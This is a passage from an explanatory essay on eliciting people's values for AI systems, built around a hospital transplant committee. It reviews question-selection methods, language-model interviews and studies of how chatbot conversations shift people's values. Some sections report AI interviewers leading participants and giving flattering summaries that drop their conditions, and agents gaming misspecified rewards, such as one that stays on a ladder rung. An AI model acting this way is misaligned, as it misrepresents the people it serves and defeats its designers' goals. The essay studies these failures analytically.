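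Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, score questions by their expected value of information, which is how much better the system's best choice becomes, on average, after it hears the answer:

Σ *P*(*r*) max<sub>*d*</sub> *EU*(*d* | *r*) − max<sub>*d*</sub> *EU*(*d*)

Here *r* runs over the answers, *d* over the options, and *EU* is an option's average worth under the current probabilities. Suppose the assistant must adopt one of two ranking rules, and the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Without asking a question, it can expect 0.5. Question 1 raises this to 0.85, so its value is 0.35. Question 2 has a value of 0.05, and the question about parents has a value of zero.

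Chajewska and colleagues designed their method for decisions such as prenatal testing, where a pregnant woman can have no test or one of two tests that differ in accuracy and risk of miscarriage. Their model had more than 70 possible outcomes, too many to assess each one with a full standard gamble. Clinicians had often used one set of values for everybody, which led to a recommendation to test all women over 35. The proposed system starts from the recorded values of earlier patients. It then asks one gamble question at a time about whichever outcome matters most at that moment, often switching outcomes between questions. It stops when the expected loss from following its current recommendation falls below a set threshold.

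That system looks only one question ahead. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, points out that this can make a system stop asking too early. Suppose the system starts with a 95% probability that a member puts life-years first. If it asks Question 1 and she answers "B", the probability falls to 70%, so the system would adopt the life-years rule whichever answer she gave. Considered alone, the question has no value, so the system doesn't ask it. But two "B"s in a row would lower the probability to 23%, and the system would adopt a different rule. By asking a second question only when the first answer is "B", the system could raise its chance of adopting the right rule from 95% to just over 97%, with an average of 1.14 questions.

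Boutilier's remedy is to plan the whole sequence. A partially observable Markov decision process, the POMDP of his title, is a planning problem in which the system can't see the true state of things, here the person's values, and must act on probabilities. At each step it can ask or decide. Leaving out a discount for delay, asking is worth

Σ *P*(*r*) *V*(*r*) − *c*

where *V*(*r*) is the value of the best next step after answer *r*, and *c* is what the question costs the person in time and effort. The system stops when deciding at once is worth at least as much as any question. Exact solutions are out of reach because a person's values can vary continuously, so Boutilier approximates them in advance, which lets the system respond quickly during the interview.

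Looking one step ahead is also unfair to people with unusual values. When the starting probabilities come from other people's answers, as in the prenatal system, a member who puts waiting first may be one of the 5%. The system would then adopt the wrong rule for her without asking her anything.

### Scoring it by the worst case

Both scores need a probability for each hypothesis, and the hospital may have no good basis for assigning these probabilities. Minimax regret doesn't need them. The regret of an option is how much worse it is than the best option. The system finds each option's largest possible regret given the answers so far, then picks the option for which that regret is smallest.

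In the original example, patient A would gain 10 more years of life than B, and B has waited 4 years longer. Suppose the member values a year of waiting as much as *t* years of life, and the system has only narrowed *t* to between 0 and 3. A is then better than B by 10 − 4*t* years of life. If the system picks A, the worst case is *t* = 3, where B would have been better by 2 years. If it picks B, the worst case is *t* = 0, where A would have been better by 10 years. So it picks A, which has the smaller maximum regret. The best next question is whether a year of waiting outweighs 2.5 years of life, because either answer reduces the maximum regret to zero.

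The system can choose different patients under the two approaches. If it had reason to think there was a 90% chance that *t* lay above 2.5, and spread the probability evenly on each side, choosing A would lose 0.9 years of life on average and choosing B only 0.5. It would then choose B under expected value, but still choose A under minimax regret. A hospital that fears a rare but serious misreading of its members might prefer minimax regret.

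Wang and Boutilier compare several ways of choosing standard-gamble questions that reduce minimax regret quickly. Updating is fast because each answer only removes part of the range of possible values. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* that one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the person's true values. Boerstler and colleagues' participants departed from their usual answer to controversial kidney pairs up to 14% of the time. At that rate, five such answers would include at least one departure about 53% of the time.

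Escamocher and colleagues therefore count mistakes instead of ruling weights out. For each candidate set of weights, they count the answers that would be mistakes if those were the person's true weights, and they keep every set whose count is within a few of the lowest. Suppose she errs 10% of the time and a false candidate disagrees with her true weights on ten of the questions. The false candidate will have eight more mistakes than the true weights, on average, so a small tolerance keeps the true weights and few others. Bayesian updating also handles mistakes, but it takes more computing and needs starting probabilities.

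### Letting a language model write the questions

All these methods choose from a prepared list of questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the questions instead. They gave it a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative and easy to answer. They called this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) and tried three versions, in which the model wrote example cases for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open questions.

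The 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like, what counts as a valid email address, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements of new cases. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and in the articles task others labelled articles from an existing collection. GATE did better than the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, or seven when the researchers also gave credit for learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on every subject. With only 20 to 30 people per method on each subject, the advantage was statistically significant for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question.

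The email task shows why questions can help. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' own descriptions than with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. Their later judgements did not differ noticeably from those of people who had written a paragraph, so there was no sign that the questions had changed their views. The experiment is now three years old, and its method had no formula for choosing the best question or deciding when to stop.

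*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses the language model for a narrower task inside the Bayesian loop. A person might ask for driving routes that are safe and have few turns. The language model turns this request into several candidate sets of weights on named concepts such as safety, and the person's choices between routes then update the candidates through a Bradley–Terry model. People can also skip a comparison and explain why it was too hard, and the language model uses these explanations to screen later questions. Suppose people can answer half the available questions, and the language model correctly classifies 80% of the answerable questions and 80% of the unanswerable ones. With a long enough list, screening would raise the share of answerable questions from 50% to 80%. If the classifications were no better than chance, the share would stay at 50%.

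### Eight questions instead of 131

Two papers from October 2026 train systems specifically to choose questions. The first, *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), used World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain to train a model that summarises each person's answers as 32 numbers, with a measure of uncertainty for each. To choose a question, the system estimates how much information the answer would give about the person's answers to other questions. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score.

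They report that VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, or 6%, and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction that a person's full set of answers would have given. A standard adaptive test of the kind examiners use, which places everyone on a single scale, stopped after 6.7 questions and kept 31%. The best of five other stopping thresholds raised this to 42%, although the paper's appendix gives 35% as the most that the test could recover.

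The improvement is small. VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of the standard test. That is about half of the full gain, so even the complete questionnaire seems to have added only about three points. The main reason is probably the last stage, in which the 32 numbers steer a language model, Llama-3-8B, towards the person's likely answers. In a separate test with full sets of answers, the steered model matched respondents 64.9% of the time, against 63.3% when the researchers steered it with an average profile. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 73% of the time, and the value model without the language model reached 78.9%. A hospital would therefore do better to read its members' profiles directly than to have a language model simulate their answers.

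The results also varied between datasets. On PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions with 62.5% of the gain, and the standard test was not distinguishably worse. On simulated food preferences, the standard test stopped after 10 questions with 93% of its own full gain, while VISTA took almost 15 to reach 96%. Xu and colleagues caution that survey answers predict behaviour only modestly. Eight questions about religion and politics are unlikely to settle how much a year on dialysis counts.

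### Training an assistant to ask about what is missing

The second paper, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), concerns unclear requests. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The researchers trained an assistant to find the questions that matter, using the same value-of-information formula as a guide.

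They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into details, hid between 1 and 15 of these, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, put its questions to a second language model that played the user. This second model could see the full description but had instructions to reveal only what the assistant asked about. The assistant then wrote its best description of the image, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained. Questions that recovered more details led to higher rewards, so nobody had to tell the assistant which questions were good.

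When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained versions recovered about the same share, 13.6% and 14.8%, so training had improved how the assistant asked questions, not how well it guessed. When the trained assistant could decide for itself when to stop asking, it asked too few questions and recovered fewer details.

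In another study, 76 people tried to reproduce pictures they could see, each using both versions of the assistant. With the trained version, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, finished sooner, and produced pictures that were closer to the originals. But the trained version's questions were about 21 words longer, so part of the drop in the number of questions came from fitting more into each one.

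Learning from participants in this setting is easier than learning from a transplant committee. The participants could check the target picture whenever they liked, every hidden detail had a correct answer, and each detail counted equally in training. A committee member who has not decided how to weigh waiting time against years of life has no existing answer to check, and an assistant trained to recover hidden details may mistake the first thing she says for her settled view.

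### When the model of her answers is wrong

If the choice model is wrong, a fixed questionnaire gives a bad estimate, and an adaptive one also uses that estimate to choose the rest of its questions. Suppose a member really puts waiting first, but the form always shows A's file before B's, which draws her towards A. She answers "A" to 70% of questions like Question 1, while the system assumes that someone with her values would do so for only 20%. After fourteen "A"s and six "B"s, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 5,300 to 1 that she puts life-years first, and further answers will tend to push the odds higher.

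The hospital can catch this by checking how well each hypothesis predicts the member's answers, as well as comparing the hypotheses' probabilities. A member who put life-years first should have answered "A" about eighteen times out of twenty, and would answer "A" fourteen times or fewer only about 1% of the time. Neither hypothesis fits her answers, but the system didn't detect this because it only compared the two with each other. The standard test's poor results on the World Values Survey may have a similar cause, since one scale can hardly describe a person's views on religion, immigration and science together.

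*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, by Keswani and others, examines adaptive question selection for moral preferences. Adaptive methods usually assume that preferences are stable and unaffected by the order of the questions, that the hypotheses include something close to the truth, and that answers contain little noise. Research in moral psychology gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions. In simulations that broke them, choosing questions adaptively sometimes did no better than choosing them at random, and sometimes did worse. Adaptive selection still worked when the instability was small and the hypotheses were roughly right.

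Question order is especially hard to control because an adaptive system chooses it based on each member's answers, so the questions can't simply be shuffled. A reasonable compromise is to set aside some questions, perhaps a quarter, for every member to answer in random order. These also provide a fair test of whether the adaptive part has learned anything.

### Close calls

The close pairs that are most informative also get the least stable answers, and information gain accounts for this only if the choice model includes a higher error rate for close pairs. Suppose the system assumes that the operator errs 10% of the time on every pair. For a question that should get opposite answers under two equally likely hypotheses, it then calculates an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If the two patients are so close that she actually errs 35% of the time, the expected gain is only 0.07 bits.

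Simpler scores can rank questions badly even when the choice model is accurate. Mahmud and colleagues score a question by taking the chance of the less likely answer under each hypothesis and averaging over the hypotheses. Questions 1 and 2 tie at 0.15 on this score, although Question 1 yields 28 times as much information, and the highest score goes to any pair on which every hypothesis predicts a 50/50 choice. Their screening for questions that people can't answer may remove some of these pairs.

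How much an error matters depends on what the hospital does with the answer. A mistake does little harm by the member's own standards if the answer only settles a choice between two patients she sees as nearly equal. But if the system uses the answer to set weights for several hundred later patients, the same mistake affects all of them, so the system should choose pairs that are a little less close.

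### Values that no hypothesis contains

Suppose the system questions the nurse who raised late referrals from poor districts, and none of its hypotheses includes late referral. Every hypothesis then makes the same prediction for two patients who differ only in how late their doctors referred them. None of the three scores is higher for a question that tests this difference, so the system never asks about it. It may become very sure of the weights she gives to years and waiting, and stop asking questions early.

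A system with too many hypotheses has the opposite problem. Soares uses the term "ambiguity identification" for finding the aspects of a situation where labelled examples give little information about what people value, so that the system can ask about them. In the parable of the tanks, a program that could do this would notice that the weather always matched the presence of tanks, and ask which of the two it should look for. But examples leave countless things open. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns one week and differences in elevation the next, and asks whether people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest.

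If all the labelled examples show people with brains, in light wind and near sea level, they contain equally little information about whether brains, wind or altitude matters. A system that ranked questions by value of information would ask about brains first, but only if it already had some idea how much each could matter. People already have such expectations. In an example from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, a child who hears three different horses called "horse" applies the word to all horses rather than to all horses except Clydesdales. Soares thought there might be a compact rule for finding the most likely ambiguities, and left it as an open problem.

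Language models now supply many of these expectations, and one that drafted the questions would almost certainly put brains before wind. It would also have blind spots, such as the secular and individualistic leanings that Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured. The hospital can start with an open question or a longer interview, and add whatever comes up to the hypotheses before the adaptive part begins. It can also count how many of each member's answers its best hypothesis failed to predict. If one member's count rises well above what the system's assumed error rate would produce, somebody should stop the questionnaire and ask her what it has left out.

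## Interviews conducted by language models

When a member's answers fit none of the system's hypotheses, the quickest way to find out why is to talk to her. An interviewer can follow up on her answers. If she says that nobody should jump the queue, the interviewer can ask what case made her think so, and she may remember a man who waited 8 years because he never complained, while families who called every week got attention. The interviewer can then write down what she seems to mean, perhaps "notice patients who don't speak up for themselves", and ask her to correct it. She might agree but add that the hospital also made the man a promise when it put him on the list.

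The main advantage of an interview over fixed questions is that it can produce a draft statement of a person's values, which the person can then dispute line by line. In the GATE experiments, GPT-4 wrote its own questions but used the answers only to predict people's judgements. Human interviewers have long drafted statements of this kind, but each can see only a few people a day, whereas a language model can interview hundreds at once.

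### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed moral graph elicitation, a method of this kind. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that isn't merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one where the two of them can talk intimately. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

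Each participant starts from a message that a user might send to a chatbot. The trial offered three: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and a question about which weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider when it responds, and GPT-4 then interviews her about what she pays attention to when making similar choices. If she offers a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 can ask what good thing it protects. If she gets stuck, GPT-4 can ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires and what that person would notice.

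GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The card includes this list because a word like "honesty" means different things to different people. One card about honesty lists the limits of the evidence for a claim, another lists ways the listener might misunderstand, and a third lists bodily sensations that show whether the speaker believes what she is saying. The participant can ask for changes to her card until she is satisfied with it.

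Many people describe nearly the same value, so a language model also looks for duplicates. When a new card matches an existing one, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents her. When the researchers later checked the merged cards with participants, 95% felt well represented by theirs.

The participants then compare cards. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, either because it clarifies what mattered about the old value or because it balances that value against something else. GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one card to the other, and participants say whether she became wiser. Each participant judges three stories. In the parenting case, they agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain, since both are meant to lead to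 a sense of achievement and curiosity does so better. When a majority agrees, an arrow labelled with the context joins the two cards. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning cards with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. Suppose the transplant committee judges "keep promises to people who wait" wiser than both "follow the rules" and "stop queue-jumping", and judges "give patients a list they can trust" wiser than "keep promises". If the hospital counts the arrows pointing to each card, "keep promises" wins by two to one. In PageRank, each card starts with 1 point and, with the usual settings, passes 85% of its total along its arrow. "Keep promises" ends with 1 + 2 × 0.85 = 2.7 points, and "a list they can trust" wins with 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 = 3.3.

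Ranking cards by PageRank could help a small group with relevant experience. In the abortion case, 60 participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As votes came in, that card rose under PageRank and slipped slightly under a simple count. But this is one card in one scenario, and it came from only 22% of the 60 conversations, or about 13 people.

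### What the 89.1% measures

For the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The resulting graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own card's final position was fair. Two comparison groups of 300 instead voted on short statements through Pol.is, the platform used for Collective Constitutional AI, and that method scored lower on every relevant question.

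The 89.1% figure measures satisfaction. The researchers never showed participants a wrong card to see whether they would accept that too, and didn't check whether the cards predicted anyone's later choices. They also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so it was unknown whether these 500 people would approve of its behavior. In an appendix, they describe the 89% as the share of people who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim than saying that people thought its position was fair.

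Participants also looked at a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. It may also mean that the cards are vague, because a card written about abortion should probably include something that matters less for homework.

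The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop of arrows in which each card beats the next. That is impressive for such divisive subjects. But GPT-4 wrote all the stories and was instructed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be with GPT-4 rather than among participants. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally good story for the opposite move and counting how many people accept it.

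### What people mean by "respect"

A stricter test of an interview is how well it predicts the person's later answers. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, applied this test to their method, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In the first of two studies, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid divided into four orchards with different owners, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully.

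Each participant explained their view of four varied examples. GPT-4 Turbo then guessed what the participant was basing these judgements on and suggested other things to consider. For example, if a participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, the model might suggest considering whether the agent stole apples or helped to pick up garbage. Participants could revise their explanations, and also explained a case that was hard for the model to classify. Finally, they labelled 50 new cases.

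The model predicted 68% of the labels correctly when it had the whole dialogue and 59% when it had only the first explanations. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable accident, and the model scored 65% with the whole dialogue and 53% with only the first explanations.

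Participants disagreed widely about respect. They used 12 different considerations between them, and only one pair relied on the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's combined labels did no better than guessing. A hospital would have good reason to interview the members of a transplant committee separately, even if they all said they wanted the assistant to be "fair".

Asking a person to make simple decisions can be a better use of their time than an interview. In the driverless-car study, a network trained on 30 of a person's decisions predicted the rest with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% from the dialogue. Making those decisions took about 7 minutes, while the dialogue took 18. In the study of respect, the same kind of training reached only 59%, probably because nobody had a list of what respect involves on an apple farm, whereas the accident cases came with a known list of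 features, such as the number and ages of the people. Interviews seem most useful for finding the considerations, and simple comparisons for weighing them afterwards.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reflection. The full dialogue gave the model more information, which would help even if participants had not reflected. Participants also labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and several said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. If a participant got the idea of stolen apples from GPT-4 Turbo, her later labels would match its model of her, and the study would count the match as accuracy.

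### Values inferred from small talk

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) avoided asking about values directly. Twenty people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks, chatted over several weeks with "Day", a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to talk like a good friend, without mentioning values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, then spent about two hours judging how a language model had interpreted them.

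In one blind test, participants rated four answers to each of five questions from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). A language model wrote all four answers, one based on the person's chats, one on the person's scores from Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, one on an arbitrary persona, and one on a persona designed to be the person's opposite. The participants had supplied three of the questions.

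| Basis of the answer | What do the wealthy owe society? | Community or individual freedom? | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Arbitrary persona | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite persona | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People could clearly tell a portrait of themselves from one of somebody else. But portraits based on weeks of conversation did little better than those based on a questionnaire, and an arbitrary persona scored close to the middle of the scale. Without the arbitrary persona for comparison, a researcher might have taken a score of 3.5 as a sign of partial success.

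Participants also compared two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire and one inferred by the model, without knowing which was which. According to the table of individual results, 15 of the 20 preferred the questionnaire chart. Yet 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values, including at least eight who had preferred the questionnaire chart. Some of the 13 may have believed this beforehand.

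The model tended to overestimate how much people cared about self-direction and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found similar leanings in models' answers. The model's estimates were also based only on what people happened to talk about. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model's picture of her would be based only on that. An interviewer could have asked about the rest of her life, although its questions would also have influenced what she said.

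### How the conversation shifts the answers

The interviewer's influence is probably the most serious source of error in this method, because it can push many people in the same direction. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured this influence in a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Participants read about another person's real dilemma, such as that of a man deciding whether to take a better job in a city where his partner didn't want to live. They wrote advice and then filled in a third of Schwartz's questionnaire. They did this three times, with a different dilemma and different items each time.

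The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommends a decision, and these instructions named no values. The other 50 used the same interface to read a fixed text, in which the same three models had restated considerations already in the dilemma.

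The researchers scored how much weight each person gave to personal concerns, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and the welfare of others. Relative to the people who had only read, this score rose by 0.43 points among those who talked with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above roughly two thirds of it. Nearly all of the change came from higher scores for self-enhancement, which covers success and power. Ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

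In the third round nobody used AI, and the differences from the control group shrank to between −0.06 and +0.08, none of them statistically significant. That round took only about six minutes, so the effect seems to have been brief. But the round also involved a new dilemma, so the experiment can't show whether the shift would have lasted longer if people had kept thinking about the old one.

A hospital could still make such a shift permanent by recording it. Suppose a committee member's questionnaire scores are +0.5 for equal treatment and +0.2 for achievement, and an interview temporarily raises her achievement score by 0.55. A profile recorded then would rank achievement first, and an assistant using it would keep that ranking long after her own priorities had returned to normal. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the interaction, separately from it, or again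 later.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the shift, because the conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading and so also gave people more time to think. Participants who rated the chatbot more highly did not shift significantly more. If a hospital asks members whether they found an interviewer helpful, it therefore can't tell from their answers which of them the interviewer influenced.

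### Leading questions and agreeable summaries

Rahman and colleagues used conversations that were supposed to be neutral. In a value interview, the interviewer has more ways to lead people, because it decides what to pursue and how to phrase the result. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a complete interview that shows how this can happen.

The participant first said that abortion is murder and that the girl should not have one. GPT-4 asked for a personal experience, and she described a time when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. GPT-4 replied that she seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection", which is more flattering than what she had said and shifts attention away from abortion. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her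 values. She said yes to both, but a religious person could hardly say no.

GPT-4 then drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christian users, because she believed that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, although it had opened the interview by asking how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. She still refused. GPT-4 then narrowed the question to her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value. The published card omits both her condition and her belief that abortion kills someone.

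Klingefjord and colleagues see the interview as a success because it found something more personal behind a slogan. The winning card in that part of the graph was about a person's relationship with her faith and conscience. But the participant might say that her main concern was the unborn child, and that the method had filtered out this concern as ideology. The same could happen to a committee member who insists that nobody may jump the queue. Asking her what good the rule protects is useful, but the hospital should also record that she wants the rule itself.

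People may accept such summaries too easily. One version of this is the Barnum effect, in which people take a vague, favourable description of themselves as accurate. A values card is fluent and usually complimentary, and people receive it after fifteen minutes of sympathetic attention. Rejecting it also means more work for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in experiments that people rate a chatbot's answers more highly when it takes their side, so training an interviewer on user ratings may make it even more flattering.

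### Telling reflection from persuasion

A defender of interviews can reply that reflection is supposed to change people's answers. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that people's values improve as they understand better what matters to them, and that averaging everyone's values would lose this learning. Recording only people's first answers would arguably lose it too. If Slovic is right that people construct preferences when asked about them, there may be no earlier answer for the interviewer to distort. And if an interviewer's good question leads a committee member to notice the patients who never complain, she has learned something about her own values.

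The results from Rahman and colleagues are some evidence against this reply. If conversation just helped people find their own values, some should have moved towards personal concerns and others towards social ones, but on average they moved the same way with all three models. Still, people might have exaggerated their concern for others at first and become more candid as they talked. The shift faded quickly, which makes a lasting discovery less likely but doesn't show which of the two answers was more considered.

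One way to test whether the interviewer influences people's answers is to assign people at random to interviewers with different instructions, some raising years of life first and others raising waiting time. The hospital could also have human interviewers question some of them. If the average answers differ by interviewer, the interviewer is influencing them. Comparing several commercial models is not enough, because they may share a bias, as the three in the experiment appeared to. The hospital would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A committee of ten is far too small for this, so the hospital should test its interviewer on people from the region before using it with the committee.

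The hospital can also repeat the questions a week later, without the interviewer and with different patients, and compare the answers with those from before and just after the interview. If a member has returned to her original answers, the assistant shouldn't rely on the ones she gave just after the interview. If she keeps the new answers, the interviewer may still have persuaded her, because persuasion can last. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

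A third test is to falsify some of the summaries. The hospital could reverse one line of a member's card, or give her somebody else's card, and see whether she objects. It would have to tell her afterwards and let her correct the record. Many people probably won't notice, since most participants in one experiment accepted at least one reversed version of their own moral opinions. Suppose half of an interviewer's cards are accurate, and people accept 90% of the accurate cards and 60% of the false ones. Then only 60% of accepted cards are accurate. If people accepted just 10% of the false cards, 90% of accepted cards would be accurate.

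When a member accepts both the true card and the false one, the hospital can ask her to compare two patients for whom the cards lead to different choices. If one card is about noticing patients who don't complain and the other is about rewarding persistence, she could compare a silent patient with one whose family calls every week. Her choice and her reason for it would be better evidence of her values than her approval of either card.

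## Separating ends from means

When a member tells the hospital why she chose the silent patient, the reason she gives may only be a step towards something else she wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the problem with a woman called Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and her choice looks the same either way. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health.

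An assistant that treats an instrumental value as a terminal one will keep pursuing it after it stops serving its purpose. Suppose the committee counts waiting time only because patients get sicker as they wait, and then a new drug keeps them stable. An assistant that had learned to value waiting time for its own sake would keep giving kidneys to whoever had waited longest. If its score were the average number of years recipients had waited, it could raise that score by postponing every transplant for a year.

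### How a small error becomes a large one

Marklund and colleagues use a small model to show that giving an assistant a little credit for the useful steps people take on the way to their goals can go badly wrong. An agent starts in an ordinary state, where it earns nothing. At each step it can try to leave, and with a small probability *ε* it reaches an instrumental state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to its goal, which earns *M* points and sends it back to the ordinary state.

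If *ε* is 0.01 and *M* is 100, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designers' scoring rule is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 5 points, only a twentieth of the goal's value, instead of −1. Under this rule, a circuit earns about 1.03 points per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and, by the correct rule, loses a point at every step, which is the worst possible result.

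This failure occurs in the model because the agent can rarely reach the goal but can repeat the instrumental step any number of times. The proof covers only this model, but a 2018 experiment with Atari games had a similar result. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

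A system that learns from human comparisons by the standard method is likely to mistake means for ends. The method assumes that a person choosing between two clips compares only the total value of what happens in each. If she also considers where each clip leaves the agent, the method treats that position as good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward for a state equals the total value they expect to follow from it, so the reward no longer separates what they want from what leads to it.

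### Asking why and asking how

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed a way to separate ends from means together with the people concerned. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he writes that people usually start from the available options and only then look for criteria. He considers this backward, because options matter only as means to achieve values. On his advice, the committee would discuss what it wants from any allocation before opening the files of A and B.

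The members would first write each wish as an objective with a verb and an object, such as "reduce deaths on the list". *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) quotes four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly for organising these objectives. "Why is that important?" leads from a means towards an end, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back to the means. "What do you mean by that?" leads from a general objective to its parts, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads from a part back to the whole.

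Part of an end is easy to mistake for a means to it. *Value-Focused Thinking*, a summary of Keeney's book, gives the example of children who die in car accidents. Saving them is part of reducing road deaths, because their deaths are among the total. Keeney therefore uses two drawings, a hierarchy that divides ends into parts and a network whose arrows run from means to ends. For the committee, fair treatment of patients from poor districts might be part of fairness, while checking referral dates is a means to it. The network includes only means that the committee controls. Drawing it often exposes gaps, such as an end that nobody has proposed a way to achieve.

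Each member may need her own drawing of means and ends, because the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point out in *Generating Objectives* that some people study to increase their salary and others because they enjoy knowing things.

Marketing researchers use a related interview called laddering, which Reynolds and Gutman described in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (1988). The interviewer starts with a feature of a product and keeps asking why it matters. In one example, a woman prefers flavoured crisps because the strong taste makes her eat fewer. Eating fewer keeps her from getting fat, which gives her a better figure and so more self-esteem. The researchers then count how often people make each link and map the common ones. A hospital that did this should keep the rare links too, or it would lose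 the nurse's point about late referrals.

In both methods, someone must decide when to stop. A member who answers "it just matters" may have reached a terminal value, or she may be tired. The interviewer can test each proposed end by asking whether she would still want the means without that end. If not, the means was only instrumental. If so, it serves another end or is an end itself.

### What waiting time is for

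Suppose three members all say that waiting time should count, and the hospital asks them why. The first thinks that years on the list give a patient a claim, regardless of anything else about him. The second cares about fairness, which to her means treating people in the order they fell ill. The third sees a long wait as a sign of worsening health. The hospital then shows them three new patients, each of whom would gain 12 years of life from a transplant.

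| | Patient C | Patient D | Patient E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years on the list | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Years since kidneys failed | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of becoming too ill for surgery this year | 5% | 10% | 40% |

Patient D's doctor referred her six years late. The first member ranks the patients C, D, E; the second ranks them D, C, E; and the third ranks them E, D, C. Each puts a different patient first, although all three would have ticked "waiting time" on a questionnaire.

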